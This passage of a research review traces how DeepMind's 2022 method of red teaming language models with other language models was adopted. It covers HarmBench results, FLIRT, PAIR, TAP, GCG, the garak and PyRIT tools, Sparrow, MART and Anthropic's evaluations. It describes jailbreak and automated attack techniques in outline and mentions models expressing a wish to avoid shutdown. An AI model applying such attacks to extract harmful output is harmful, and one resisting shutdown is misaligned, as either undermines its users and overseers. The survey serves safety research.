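The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on the 320 text behaviours reserved for testing. HarmBench's averages cover different sets of models for different attacks, so the first column covers only the 19 open models that were tested with every text attack. GCG adds a string of tokens to a request and improves the string using the target's gradients. AutoDAN evolves hand-written jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In PAIR and TAP, a chat model keeps rewriting the request. "Direct request" means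 sending the behaviour to the target as written.

| Attack | Average, 19 open models | Llama 2 70B | R2D2 | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54.2 | 39.1 | 6.3 | – |
| AutoDAN | 52.4 | 2.8 | 17.2 | – |
| TAP | 51.5 | 13.8 | 61.9 | 43.3 |
| PAIR | 45.9 | 14.4 | 47.8 | 39.4 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 38.0 | 7.8 | 43.1 | – |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 34.2 | 2.4 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Zero-shot | 29.8 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 18.9 |
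| Direct request | 29.5 | 3.1 | 15.0 | 20.9 |

Zero-shot generation did no better than asking the target directly, so its score mostly reflects how readily the weaker targets complied with harmful requests of any kind. The few-shot generator scored about eight percentage points higher and ranked ninth of the 16 text attacks, ahead of three gradient searches and the human-written jailbreaks. It rarely succeeded against the well-protected Llama 2 models.

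The old method compares better on R2D2, the team's own defended model, which they trained on a pool of GCG attacks that they kept updating as the model changed. GCG's success rate was 69.4% on Zephyr, a similar model without this defence, but only 6.3% on R2D2. The few-shot generator's rate fell less, from 63.7% to 43.1%. A developer who tested R2D2 with GCG alone would have thought it nearly safe, but the few-shot generator would have shown otherwise, even though its average success rate is 16 points lower than GCG's.

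These scores are dated, since every target except R2D2 is from 2023. Even then, the ranking of attacks was unstable. Zero-shot generation had the highest success rate of any attack on Claude 2.1, but that rate was only 3.9%, and its lead over the next attack amounts to about three behaviours out of 320.

### Whether the test suited the method

HarmBench measures whether an attack can obtain one particular reply. Perez and colleagues instead searched a very large number of questions for those that would produce a bad reply of any kind. They wanted to find failures such as a chatbot giving out a hospital's telephone number as its own, which no list of harmful requests would include. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix, where they treat the 2022 search for offensive language as a single broad behaviour and write that the tests for leaked text, contact details and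 bias between groups do not fit their definition of the task.

HarmBench's scoring also hides the benefit of generating many test cases, because its attack success rate is the share of test cases that succeed. If each test case had an independent 3% chance of success, the method would score 3%, although 100 test cases would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. The true benefit would be smaller, because some behaviours resist every attempt and the chances therefore aren't independent. But DeepMind's zero-shot generator found its 18,444 failures in the target model at a rate of only 3.7%. In the PAIR paper's standard set-up, by contrast, PAIR can try up to 90 prompts for one request and submit the one that works.

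A low score on HarmBench shows that the untrained generators are poor tools for finding out whether a determined person could misuse a model, but not that they are poor at surveying what a model gets wrong with ordinary users. Developers need to know about both, but by 2024 much of the research had shifted to misuse.

### AutoRedTeamer's few-shot attack

A year later, *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported similar tests on newer models. The system has two AI agents. One reads recent research papers, picks promising attacks and writes the code for them. The other chooses and combines attacks from the resulting library, using a record of what has worked before. The library includes an attack called FewShot, which an appendix credits to the 2022 paper.

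The team used 240 HarmBench behaviours. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent and includes Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search from 2024, for comparison.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82 | 69 | 96 | 28 |
| TAP | 60 | 66 | 88 | 5 |
| PAIR | 60 | 53 | 81 | 4 |
| FewShot | 42 | 3 | 38 | 0 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18 | 16 | 71 | 0 |

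FewShot was nearly useless on its own against the two best-protected models. The agent still used it, often as the first step in a chain of attacks on Llama 3.1. A full FewShot run on that model took 56 minutes, compared with more than six hours for TAP.

However, these scores may not belong to the 2022 method. In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues describe FewShot in almost the same words as HarmBench, including the step that needs the target's token probabilities, but they assume that the attacker has no access to these. In their main text, they credit the few-shot attack to a different paper, by Wei and colleagues (2023), whose method places sample exchanges in the prompt to influence the target. Another of their tables lists that method as ICA, with the same 42% success rate on Llama 3.1 as FewShot. On Mixtral 8x7B, FewShot succeeded 38% of the time, whereas HarmBench's few-shot generator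 had succeeded about 60% of the time on the same two kinds of behaviour.

The team most likely ran Wei's attack and took the description of another few-shot method from HarmBench. Elsewhere, AutoRedTeamer lists the 2022 paper as an example of red teaming by human experts, which suggests that the team did not know it well. AutoRedTeamer is therefore better evidence of HarmBench's influence than of anyone using DeepMind's generator in 2025.

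### Descendants that choose their examples better

Two papers from 2023 aimed to do the same thing as the 2022 paper with fewer questions. Both rebuilt the few-shot generator as a baseline, and their own methods changed how the search uses earlier results.

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues at Amazon, 2023) replaced the fixed pool with a feedback loop. The attacker writes a new prompt based on a handful of examples, which are hand-written at the start. If the new prompt draws unsafe output from the target, it can replace one of the examples used for the next attempt. The most effective version scores every example and replaces the lowest-scoring one whenever a new prompt scores higher. The score can combine several aims, such as success, variety and harmless wording, each with its own weight.

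The main targets were versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, and two image classifiers checked whether the images were unsafe. Against the standard version, this strategy led to unsafe images 85.2% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the team's copy of DeepMind's few-shot generator. Against a small language model, the two methods led to toxic text 50.9% and 9.9% of the time, respectively.

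The copy drew from a pool of only 1,000 zero-shot prompts, whereas DeepMind had 500,000. Mehrabi and colleagues point out that no temperature setting can help if the pool contains no successful examples, which is much less likely with a larger pool. Their results show that a feedback loop works better when the tester can make only a few attempts, but not which method would work better at DeepMind's scale.

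The loop also brought back the old problem of repetition. Against one safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, with the open model BLOOM as the attacker, 86.6% of the prompts succeeded but only 3.9% were unique. The attacker's parameters never changed, so an attacker can become repetitive without any training, because its prompt fills up with near-copies of one success. The few-shot copy kept more than 95% of its prompts unique in the same series of tests. Adding variety to the score reduced the repetition but also lowered the success rate somewhat.

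Amazon later adapted FLIRT to test its Nova models for unsafe replies and needless refusals, in several languages and over several turns of conversation, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025). Human evaluators supply the first prompts, and the attacking model is still called "red-LM". Amazon is therefore making operational use of a method derived from the 2022 few-shot generator, which the FLIRT paper credits as its source.

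The other paper, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, is by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) from Seoul National University and the Korean company Naver, a different group from the Lee and colleagues who trained attackers with GFlowNets. Lee, Lee and colleagues take their goal of finding many varied failures directly from the 2022 paper. They object that DeepMind's few-shot and supervised generators need the target's reply to every question in the pool before they can start, which is expensive when a company charges for each reply.

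Their program tries to predict which questions are worth asking. It converts each question into an embedding and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the judge's score for an untested question from the scores of similar ones and also gives the uncertainty of the estimate. It then looks for questions with a high expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI}(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(L(u) - L^{+},\, 0)\big], \qquad L(u) = f(u) - \lambda\, g(u).$$

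Here $f(u)$ is the judge's score for the reply to question $u$, and $g(u)$ is the Self-BLEU overlap after adding $u$ to the successful questions found so far. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much variety matters, and $L^{+}$ is a reference value from the questions already tried. A question can have a high expected improvement because it will probably succeed or because its outcome is very uncertain, so the search also explores unfamiliar subjects. In a second version, the program also replaces words in the chosen question with alternatives that a language model suggests.

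One test used a pool of a million zero-shot questions and allowed 20,000 questions to BlenderBot. Random picks from the pool succeeded 0.8% of the time, the better of two few-shot copies of DeepMind's generators 7.4%, and the supervised copy 12.0%. The word-swapping version reached 39.1%, or about 7,800 failures, and its successful questions were slightly more varied than those of the few-shot copy. The few-shot and supervised copies did worse even though they had access to BlenderBot's replies to the whole pool, 50 times the official limit.

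This is a fairer test of the 2022 generators than HarmBench because it scores them on what they were built to do and includes the supervised version. The ranking also held when the team allowed only questions that were not themselves offensive, with success rates of 3.3% for the few-shot copy, 5.4% for the supervised copy and 15.6% for a word-swapping search. The team used the same classifier to guide the search and to count successes, so part of the gap may come from the classifier's mistakes.

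### Attacks with other origins

Most of the attacks that lead HarmBench's ranking don't derive from DeepMind's 2022 method. Gradient-based suffix search appends tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping them to make a compliant reply more probable. The best-known version is GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It needs no attacker model, only access to the target's parameters. Mazeika and colleagues group it with the 2019 trigger search by Wallace and colleagues and with AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that they describe as similar to GCG except in how it selects candidates. Both are older than the DeepMind paper, so GCG's technique has a clear lineage that doesn't include that paper.

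PAIR looks much more like DeepMind's method. One chat model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the exchange, and the first model uses the reply and score to write a new one. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) say PAIR was inspired by social engineering, or manipulating people into giving up secrets. They cite the 2022 paper once, as an earlier attempt at automation that is hard to use widely because it needs prompt engineering. They compare PAIR with GCG and with human-written jailbreaks, but not with any of the 2022 generators.

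The criticism is a little unfair, because PAIR depends on three carefully written sets of instructions. When Chao and colleagues removed the sample attacks from these, the success rate against one target fell from 93% to 76%. PAIR differs from the 2022 method mainly because its attacker model reads the target's replies and writes out how to improve its next attack, which few models could have done well in early 2022. Chao and colleagues knew the DeepMind paper, so it may have influenced them, but they credit it only with raising a problem to solve.

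TAP extends PAIR by trying several rewrites at each step and discarding the unpromising ones before they reach the target. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) say that they build on PAIR, which they describe as a single chain within their tree. Their overview of earlier attacks cites Casper and colleagues, who extended the 2022 paper, but not the 2022 paper itself. Any influence of DeepMind's method on TAP would have come through PAIR or the work of Casper and colleagues.

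Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts, changes them and retains the better ones. Rainbow Teaming, by Samvelyan and colleagues (2024), sorts its population into a grid by type of harm and style of attack, so that a strong prompt in one cell cannot displace prompts in the others. This approach comes from a branch of evolutionary computing that seeks many different good solutions instead of a single best one. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, another long-established technique. Like the 2022 method, Rainbow Teaming aims for variety and has a language model write the prompts, but neither feature is specific enough to show that it derives from that method.

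### What a place among the baselines shows

Using the 2022 method as a baseline is stronger evidence of uptake than citing it in an introduction, because researchers have to read the method closely enough to rebuild it. FLIRT and the Bayesian method go further and count as extensions. Each names the 2022 generators as its starting point, identifies a fault in them and keeps a recognisable part. FLIRT keeps the examples in the prompt, and the Bayesian method keeps the zero-shot pool.

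HarmBench may have done more than the original paper to keep the few-shot generator in use. AutoRedTeamer's description of the generator appears to come from HarmBench, and a researcher who takes the generator from there gets the altered version, with target strings and repeated rounds. Mazeika and colleagues also credit the 2022 paper, together with GCG, for their definition of red teaming as the search for test cases that produce a given behaviour. This made the DeepMind paper part of the standard account of that problem, although the definition fits GCG much better and the paper had only partly addressed the problem.

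Researchers also choose baselines for reasons that have little to do with quality. An old, simple, well-known method is easy to run and easy to beat, and reviewers expect to see it. None of these comparisons shows that anyone preferred the original generators for real testing. In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues wrote that companies still relied on manual red teaming. Amazon's use of FLIRT the following year is a clear exception, but FLIRT is an improved version of the original method.

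## Code and documentation of open-source testing tools

Researchers use benchmarks such as HarmBench to compare attacks. A company testing its own chatbot is more likely to download a tool that runs many attacks automatically. Such a tool's code, documentation and papers show which attacks its makers chose and whose work they credited.

Two of these tools, garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, can have one language model attack another while a classifier or a third model scores the replies. Garak's developers cite the 2022 paper for this idea, but PyRIT's do not.

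### garak, a scanner for language models

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) present *garak*, a free Python program whose name stands for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. Three of the five authors work at the chip company NVIDIA. The team modelled garak on Nmap, which finds the computers and services on a network by sending out packets of data and analysing the responses. Similarly, garak sends prompts to a language model and analyses its replies.

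Garak's team calls each attack a "probe", and most probes work through a fixed list of prompts. One contains 666 jailbreaks that people shared online. Another asks for programming help and checks whether the software packages the model recommends exist, because a criminal could publish malware under an invented name. Some of garak's judges search the reply for a telltale phrase, while others are trained classifiers. The program can also paraphrase the prompts, or translate them into another language and back, before sending them.

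Two tables in the paper list the probes and their sources. The probes include GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, so by mid-2024 a tester could run most of the top attacks in HarmBench's ranking without reimplementing them from the original papers. The tables credit both the PAIR and TAP probes to Mehrotra and colleagues, who invented only TAP. The team cites PAIR's inventors, Chao and colleagues, only outside the tables.

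The tables also list an attacker model that holds conversations with the target, and give its source as "this work". The main text describes this attack generator without mentioning DeepMind. Derczynski and colleagues discuss how Perez and colleagues trained a language model for this job only in an appendix, where they call the method complex and "non-trivial to replicate". They instead chose the simplest approach they could think of.

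They wanted an attacker model because fixed lists of prompts become outdated. Once a list is public, developers train their models to handle it, sometimes by accident because the list ends up in training text taken from the web. Scores then improve even though fewer of the prompts resemble current problems. Large lists are also cumbersome to run repeatedly during development. Perez and colleagues had instead been concerned about the cost of human testers.

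### How the attack generator works

The garak team trained the attacker on the human attacks that Anthropic released in 2022. They prepared and used it as follows:

1. A small public classifier, trained on online comments, looks for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot gave a toxic reply.
2. A program goes through these conversations and pairs each human message with the chatbot reply that came just before it. The opening message has no earlier reply, so it gets an empty one. The program leaves out the toxic reply itself, because the attacker needs to learn what provokes such a reply, not how to write one.
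3. The team fine-tunes the smallest version of GPT-2 on these pairs. Given a chatbot's reply, the model learns to write what a human attacker might say next.
4. In a test, the attacker opens the conversation and the two models take turns until each has had five. The classifier from the first step scores the target's replies and counts any score above 0.5 as toxic.

The attacker reads only the target's latest reply, so it can't follow a plan over several turns. The developers acknowledge that this design is very basic.

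The supervised generator is the most similar of the four in the 2022 paper, because it also learned from attacks that had already worked. The table compares them.

| | DeepMind's supervised attacker | garak's attack generator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gopher, 280 billion parameters | GPT-2, smallest version |
| Training examples | About 16,600 questions written by a model | Messages written by people |
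| Passes through the examples | 1 | 40 |
| Output | Single questions | One side of a conversation |
| Judge's training data | Conversations with chatbots | Online comments |

DeepMind's team made only one training pass over its data to avoid memorisation. Garak's attacker was trained for 40 passes, so it may largely be repeating the messages that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote. That would make it less useful because, as Derczynski and colleagues point out, many developers have used the same data to make their models safer. A target may therefore have already learned to handle these exact messages.

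The team's published code for choosing the conversations also differs from their description. It checks only whether the classifier rated the chatbot's first reply as toxic. The code keeps messages from the whole conversation if it did, and otherwise skips the conversation, even if a later reply was toxic. The attacker therefore learned from people who succeeded with their first message, and had few examples of someone gradually leading a chatbot to give toxic replies.

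To keep the attacker up to date, garak records every successful attack, and users can retrain the attacker on this record. One sample run of garak's probes against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 11,426 entries. Users can also replace the toxicity classifier with one for another kind of failure, and use it both to select new training conversations and to score the replies. Perez and colleagues had also changed how they judged replies when looking for new harms, but their prompted attacker needed no retraining.

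### What garak's toxicity rates show

Derczynski and colleagues tried the attacker on seven models and measured the share of replies that the classifier rated as toxic.

| Target | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 26.7% |
| GPT-2 | 17.0% |
| GPT-3 | 10.5% |
| Wizard uncensored | 5.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% |

Even a tiny model from 2019 could get a toxic reply from GPT-4, which supports the team's claim that an attacker that needs little compute is better than none. The highest rates of toxic replies came from OPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are older models that mostly continue text.

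The rates are too rough for finer comparisons. The paper gives the number of conversations per target as 10 in one place and 20 in another, which makes 50 or 100 replies. The larger number must be closer, since 1.0% of 50 would be half a reply. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then differ by about two toxic replies, which could easily be chance.

The rates don't show how much the fine-tuning helped, because the team didn't test the targets with ordinary messages or the original human attacks. The classifier that counted the successes had also picked the training examples, and the team describes its quality as unknown. An attacker trained this way may partly learn to provoke replies that the classifier misjudges, as the attacker trained with the CREAK data did in the experiment by Casper and colleagues.

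The attacker's messages also tend to be openly offensive. The team could not finish testing Cohere's models because the company's service rejected such toxic prompts. A filter on incoming messages would stop many of garak's attacks but let through most of DeepMind's zero-shot questions, which were rarely offensive. The difference probably comes from the crowdworkers' messages in garak's training data.

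Derczynski and colleagues warn against using garak's results as a benchmark. They designed garak to show testers where to look, and what counts as a failure depends on the chatbot's purpose.

The attack generator is a deliberately simplified extension of the 2022 method, by the levels of uptake used for research papers. The idea came from DeepMind and the training data from Anthropic, although Ethan Perez worked on both projects. The remark about replication is fair for the attacker trained by reinforcement learning, but less so for the zero-shot and few-shot generators, which several teams had rebuilt by early 2024. The garak team seems to have seen the 2022 paper as being about training an attacker, as Feffer and colleagues later did. This reputation may have kept some developers from trying the easier zero-shot and few-shot generators.

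### PyRIT and Microsoft's own testing

Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, on 22 February 2024 for security professionals and machine learning engineers. According to SecurityWeek, it began in 2022 as a set of scripts for the company's own use. Microsoft was adding generative AI to many more products, and its red team could no longer test them all by hand. The products were also becoming harder to test because some accepted images and sound and others could operate external tools.

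PyRIT consists of parts that a tester can combine. In the simplest tests, it takes a list of prompts, changes them, for example by encoding the text, and sends them to the target. In an adaptive test, the tester states an objective and an attacker model writes a message meant to achieve it. A scorer then checks whether the target's reply meets the objective. If it doesn't, the attacker model is given the reply and writes another message, and this repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of turns. The most elaborate attacks use half a dozen models to write and refine the messages.

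PyRIT's attacker, target and scorer have the same roles as the three models in the 2022 paper. DeepMind's attacker generated its questions without access to the target's replies, whereas PyRIT's is given one stated objective and uses each reply to write its next prompt, much as PAIR does.

By 2024, Microsoft's red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, including pre-release tests of its Copilot assistants and of Phi-3, a family of small language models. A large developer was therefore clearly using automated red teaming in its operations, though not necessarily DeepMind's version of it. Microsoft also agreed with DeepMind about the limits of automation. It told users that PyRIT was "not a replacement for manual red teaming", as SecurityWeek reported, and that it was meant to find likely problem areas for a person to explore.

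### Where PyRIT's set-up came from

Microsoft's 2024 paper about its tool PyRIT has 27 references, including PAIR and TAP but not DeepMind's 2022 paper. By June 2026, the *Bibliography* in PyRIT's documentation listed 83 works, including PAIR, TAP, HarmBench and garak, but not DeepMind's paper or Anthropic's study of human red teaming.

This omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because only four of the 83 works date from before 2023. One of the four describes a general algorithm for training neural networks, and another describes a collection of toxic prompts. Many of the newer works describe particular attacks or sets of test prompts. PyRIT's bibliography apparently lists mainly works that the tool uses or the documentation discusses, and it doesn't need to cover the history of the field. It also omits AdaTest, although Microsoft's own researchers were using GPT-3 to write tests by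 2021.

An indirect link is possible, because at least three works in the bibliography (those on PAIR, HarmBench and garak) cite the 2022 paper. Anyone at Microsoft who read them closely would have come across it. But in the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues mention DeepMind's method only as one that is hard to use widely, so their paper is unlikely to have encouraged a reader to adopt it.

The dates also complicate this route, because PAIR appeared in October 2023, when Microsoft's scripts were already at least nine months old. If the scripts already had an attacker model talking to a target, this part of PyRIT came from somewhere else, perhaps DeepMind, AdaTest or the red team's own experience. If they only sent prepared prompts, the adaptive attacker could have come from PAIR. SecurityWeek's description of them as "a set of scripts" is consistent with both possibilities.

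PyRIT counts as parallel work because it resembles the 2022 method in outline but has none of its more specific features, such as the weighted sampling of earlier successes or the progression from zero-shot questions to reinforcement learning.

### Why both tools include TAP

Both garak and PyRIT include TAP, but neither includes the zero-shot or few-shot generator from 2022. TAP's design suggests why. In the standard set-up, its attacker model writes four variations of a harmful request, and a second model, the evaluator, discards any that no longer ask for the same thing. The evaluator then scores the target's answers to the rest from 1 to 10, and the search ends if an answer scores 10. Otherwise, TAP keeps up to ten of the highest-scoring prompts and the attacker writes new variations of each, for at most ten rounds.

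Mehrotra and colleagues tested the two main parts of this procedure on GPT-4 Turbo with 50 harmful requests. The full version succeeded on 84% of them and sent the target an average of 22.5 prompts per request. The success rate fell to 48% when the attacker wrote only one variation at a time. When the evaluator no longer discarded off-topic prompts, the success rate was 72% and the average number of prompts rose to 55.4. Writing several variations therefore improved the success rate more than discarding prompts did, and discarding mainly saved money by reducing the number of prompts sent.

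Chao and colleagues found that PAIR took about 34 seconds and cost less than three cents to jailbreak the open model Vicuna, and that the tester needed no specialised hardware. GCG took nearly two hours on an expensive graphics processor.

These costs suit someone who has a list of forbidden requests and wants to know which of them a product will fulfil. DeepMind's zero-shot generator covers a wider range of failures, but half a million questions are expensive for a company that pays for each reply. The standard tools are therefore better at checking for known dangers than at discovering unexpected ones. garak's attack generator is a partial exception because it counts any toxic reply as a success, but toxicity is the only harm it looks for.

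### PyRIT in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Microsoft built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its cloud service for developing AI applications. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes the result as a way for customers to see how their own model or application behaves under attack. The feature, then in public preview, made automated red teaming available to developers who might never have installed a separate tool.

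By March 2026, PyRIT could run standard sets of tests covering hundreds of objectives, according to the tool's home page, Microsoft's *PyRIT*. Its ready-made attacks included TAP and Crescendo. Crescendo, which came from Microsoft researchers, begins with harmless questions and gradually escalates. Although PyRIT was built to automate red teaming, Microsoft had also added a graphical interface for people who prefer to write the attacks themselves.

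Microsoft publishes PyRIT's code on GitHub, where users can bookmark a project with a "star" or make their own copy, called a "fork". Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, counted 2,851 stars and 552 forks in September 2025, up from about 1,500 and 266 in July 2024. These figures measure attention more than use, since a star takes one click and many people who run a tool never fork its code.

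*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, an outside review by the Cloud Security Alliance, reports hands-on tests of how well PyRIT can attack AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. The reviewers praised PyRIT's handling of long conversations, its scoring and its record-keeping. They found it weaker at tracking an agent's internal state and analysing behaviour over long periods.

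The 2022 method would have the same weakness, because its judge checks the target's reply for the failure. An agent can delete a file or store a false instruction in its memory and still write a polite reply. To catch this, a tester needs a judge that can inspect the agent's actions as well as its replies.

### What a missing citation in software can show

Reviewers expect scientists to say where their ideas came from, but software developers face little such pressure. Developers mostly cite a paper to tell users what a feature does, so they may leave out a source that everyone on the team knows.

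The appendix to the garak paper shows that garak's developers knew the 2022 paper and set out to build a simpler attack generator. Without the appendix, the generator would look as if it had been developed independently. PyRIT's developers may have had a similar reason for their design and not recorded it.

PyRIT probably doesn't include any of DeepMind's generators, because its developers name the source of many individual attacks but don't cite the 2022 paper. As a result, people who learn automated red teaming from PyRIT's documentation will read about PAIR and TAP but not DeepMind's method.

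A developer's citation of a paper may mean more than one in a research article, since developers gain little from citing papers out of habit. The remark in garak's appendix is especially informative because it explains what the team wanted from the 2022 method and why they did not copy it. For PyRIT, the best evidence would be the 2022 scripts, which might contain some of DeepMind's more specific choices.

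## AI developers' research papers and the authors' later work

Between 2022 and 2024, teams at DeepMind, Google, Meta and OpenAI reused or tested parts of the 2022 method and credited it. Anthropic, where the 2022 paper's lead author went to work, also had a language model write attack prompts on a large scale, but did not cite the paper for this technique.

### DeepMind's next chatbot

In September 2022, seven months after the red-teaming paper, DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a research chatbot that could look up answers with Google Search. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) explain how they trained it to give answers that people prefer while following 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice. One model predicted which reply people would prefer, and another estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken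 a given rule.

Sparrow learned by continuing conversations. Some started from an existing set of questions, some from conversations with people, and some from Sparrow talking to itself. The rest started with questions from an attacker model. The team produced these questions with the zero-shot generator from 2022, keeping its one-line heading for a numbered list of questions but adding two blanks. A program filled one blank with an adjective such as "medical" or "legal", and the other with either "someone" or "an AI". The team cited the 2022 paper, and the shared heading alone would be good evidence that the method came from it.

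In the 2022 experiments, the questions were used to find faults in a chatbot whose parameters stayed fixed. DeepMind used them to train Sparrow, updating its parameters based on the rewards its answers earned. Perez and colleagues had suggested this kind of training as one way to repair the faults.

DeepMind had trained attackers to provoke bad replies, and it also reused the method to train Sparrow to avoid them. Glaese and colleagues say they extended the reinforcement learning set-up from the 2022 paper and from a DeepMind project on supporting answers with quotations. Like the 2022 attacker, Sparrow learned through an actor-critic algorithm with a KL penalty, and the team froze 64 of its 80 layers.

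People still did the testing. Each participant received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had. The team collected 14,576 of these conversations from successive versions of Sparrow and used them to train and check the model that detected broken rules. In the final evaluation, participants got Sparrow to break the rule 8% of the time. To test for bias, the team used three existing datasets, although the 2022 paper had a method for generating group names automatically.

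Adding adversarial conversations to the training data made Sparrow break fewer rules, but it is unclear how much the model-written questions helped, because the experiment combined conversations from people with those from the attacker. Sparrow did not improve on some rules, including those against medical and legal advice, even though the attacker had asked about both subjects. The researchers suspect that Sparrow found convincing web pages on such topics, and that they had collected too few human conversations about some rules. Having too few human conversations would also limit what an attacker can contribute, because extra questions help little if the judge has seen too few examples to score the answers well.

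### Anthropic's model-written prompts

Anthropic needed harmful requests for a similar reason. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) introduced a method in which a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a written principle and then revises it. The team trains a new model on the revisions, then continues with reinforcement learning in which a model, rather than people, judges which reply is less harmful.

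The team had 42,496 attack prompts written by people, mostly from Anthropic's human red-teaming study. They generated another 140,335 by giving a language model a few examples to imitate, and added 491,142 model-written prompts for the reinforcement learning stage. There were about 15 times as many model-written attack prompts as human-written ones.

Bai and colleagues cite no source for this step. Their list of contributions credits co-author Sandipan Kundu with work on generating prompts automatically. They cite the 2022 paper elsewhere, in saying they hope that a chatbot that explains its objections will make automated red teaming easier to scale up. They evidently did not think of their prompt generation as red teaming, and in one sense they were right, because the main text describes no judge that picked out the successful prompts and no search for better ones. As described there, the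 method is ordinary few-shot prompting, which predates the DeepMind paper.

Ethan Perez is one of the paper's authors, so the team had someone to ask about the DeepMind method. The contributions list credits him with helping to build Anthropic's evaluation framework and with conversations that shaped the ideas. He may well have suggested generating the prompts, but the paper doesn't connect him to that step.

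### From provoking harm to measuring dispositions

Perez's influence is much clearer in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which he led at Anthropic. For the simplest of its 154 sets of test questions, the team had a language model write yes-or-no questions about a trait. For more complex tests, such as sentences used to test for gender bias, they used several rounds of generation and filtering.

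Most of the questions ask what a model would say or prefer, and do not try to provoke it. Some, for example, ask whether it would want to avoid being shut down. Each question is labeled with the answer that would indicate the trait, so a tester only has to check how often the model chooses that answer. Because every model gets the same questions, the team could also compare models of different sizes and with different amounts of training. They found that larger models and those with more training on human feedback sometimes did worse. For instance, training on human feedback made models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down.

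This design needs no classifier to judge each reply, but the labels can be wrong. Microsoft's AdaTest kept a person in the loop because it had the same problem. Anthropic instead had crowdworkers check samples of the questions, and the workers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels.

The evaluations still used a language model to write tests in bulk but did not involve searching for inputs that cause failures. They can reveal a tendency that no single offensive reply would show. However, a model that says it would resist shutdown might not do so, while a chatbot has already done harm when it gives out a stranger's telephone number.

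### Google's recipes and Meta's training rounds

In November 2023, Google and Meta each published a method that addressed a limitation of the 2022 paper. Google's team wanted to tailor tests to a particular product, and Meta's team wanted to fix the target model as well as test it.

*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) divides the writing of test cases into steps. A developer first asks a language model for lists of dangerous activities, kinds of text and regions of the world. The developer edits the lists, then has the model combine items from each into a request, such as one for a social media post about vandalising a statue in a particular city. The model also explains why each request is harmful and suits the region. These explanations keep the model on task and serve as labels for the test cases.

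The team searched for keywords in AART's test cases and in those generated with three prompts adapted from the 2022 paper. Dangerous activities appeared in 38% of AART's test cases and 21% of the others, while regions appeared in 41% and 0%. The difference in regions was almost inevitable, since the adapted prompts printed in the paper ask for dangerous content without mentioning regions. The researchers did not report sending the test cases to a target model, so the comparison shows that AART follows a developer's specifications but not that it finds more failures.

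Radharapu and colleagues say their method, AART, builds on the 2022 paper, among other work, and resembles its prompting methods. AART therefore extends the zero-shot generator, the simplest in the 2022 paper. They also write that AART helped Google launch several products, which they do not name. If so, an extension of that generator was in operational use by late 2023.

Meta's method trains the attacker and the target in alternating rounds, as Perez and colleagues had proposed. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, started both from the same 65-billion-parameter model and wrote about 2,400 attack prompts by hand, 1,700 of them for training. Each round has four steps:

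1. The attacker receives a prompt that worked earlier and writes similar ones.
2. The target replies, and two reward models score the replies for safety and helpfulness.
3. The team fine-tunes the attacker on the prompts that drew unsafe replies.
4. They fine-tune the target on its own replies that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

The attacker combines two of the 2022 methods for generating attacks, learning from past successes both as examples in its prompt and through fine-tuning. After four rounds, the safety reward model rated 4.8% of the target's replies to a separate set of human-written attacks as unsafe, down from 31.4%. Human raters found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The human figures are more trustworthy because the target had been trained to satisfy that reward model.

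The attacker succeeded about 30% of the time in the first round and 32% in the second, but only 10% in the fourth. By then it was finding too few failures to supply another round of training, so the team stopped, although the target still failed 8% of the time by human judgement. This fell short of the hope in the 2022 paper that joint training would keep finding and fixing failures. Ge and colleagues suggest that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop, such as human ones.

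The MART team also tested few-shot prompting, which they credited to the 2022 paper, as a baseline. This baseline produced the fewest successful attacks and the smallest gain in safety. The team cites the 2022 paper as evidence that training an attacker is feasible, but describes repeated attack and repair as a common approach, citing 2019 work by Dinan and colleagues and Meta's own Llama 2. MART therefore extends the 2022 attacker, but its alternating rounds come from older work. MART has since been used as a baseline itself, for example in *MTSA* (2025), which presents a method for making models safer in longer conversations.

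### OpenAI's attacker with a reward for every goal

In December 2024, OpenAI published the most thorough reworking of the trained attacker by another company. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) address the trade-off between successful attacks and varied ones that the 2022 paper had exposed. They have one model choose many different goals and train another to achieve them.

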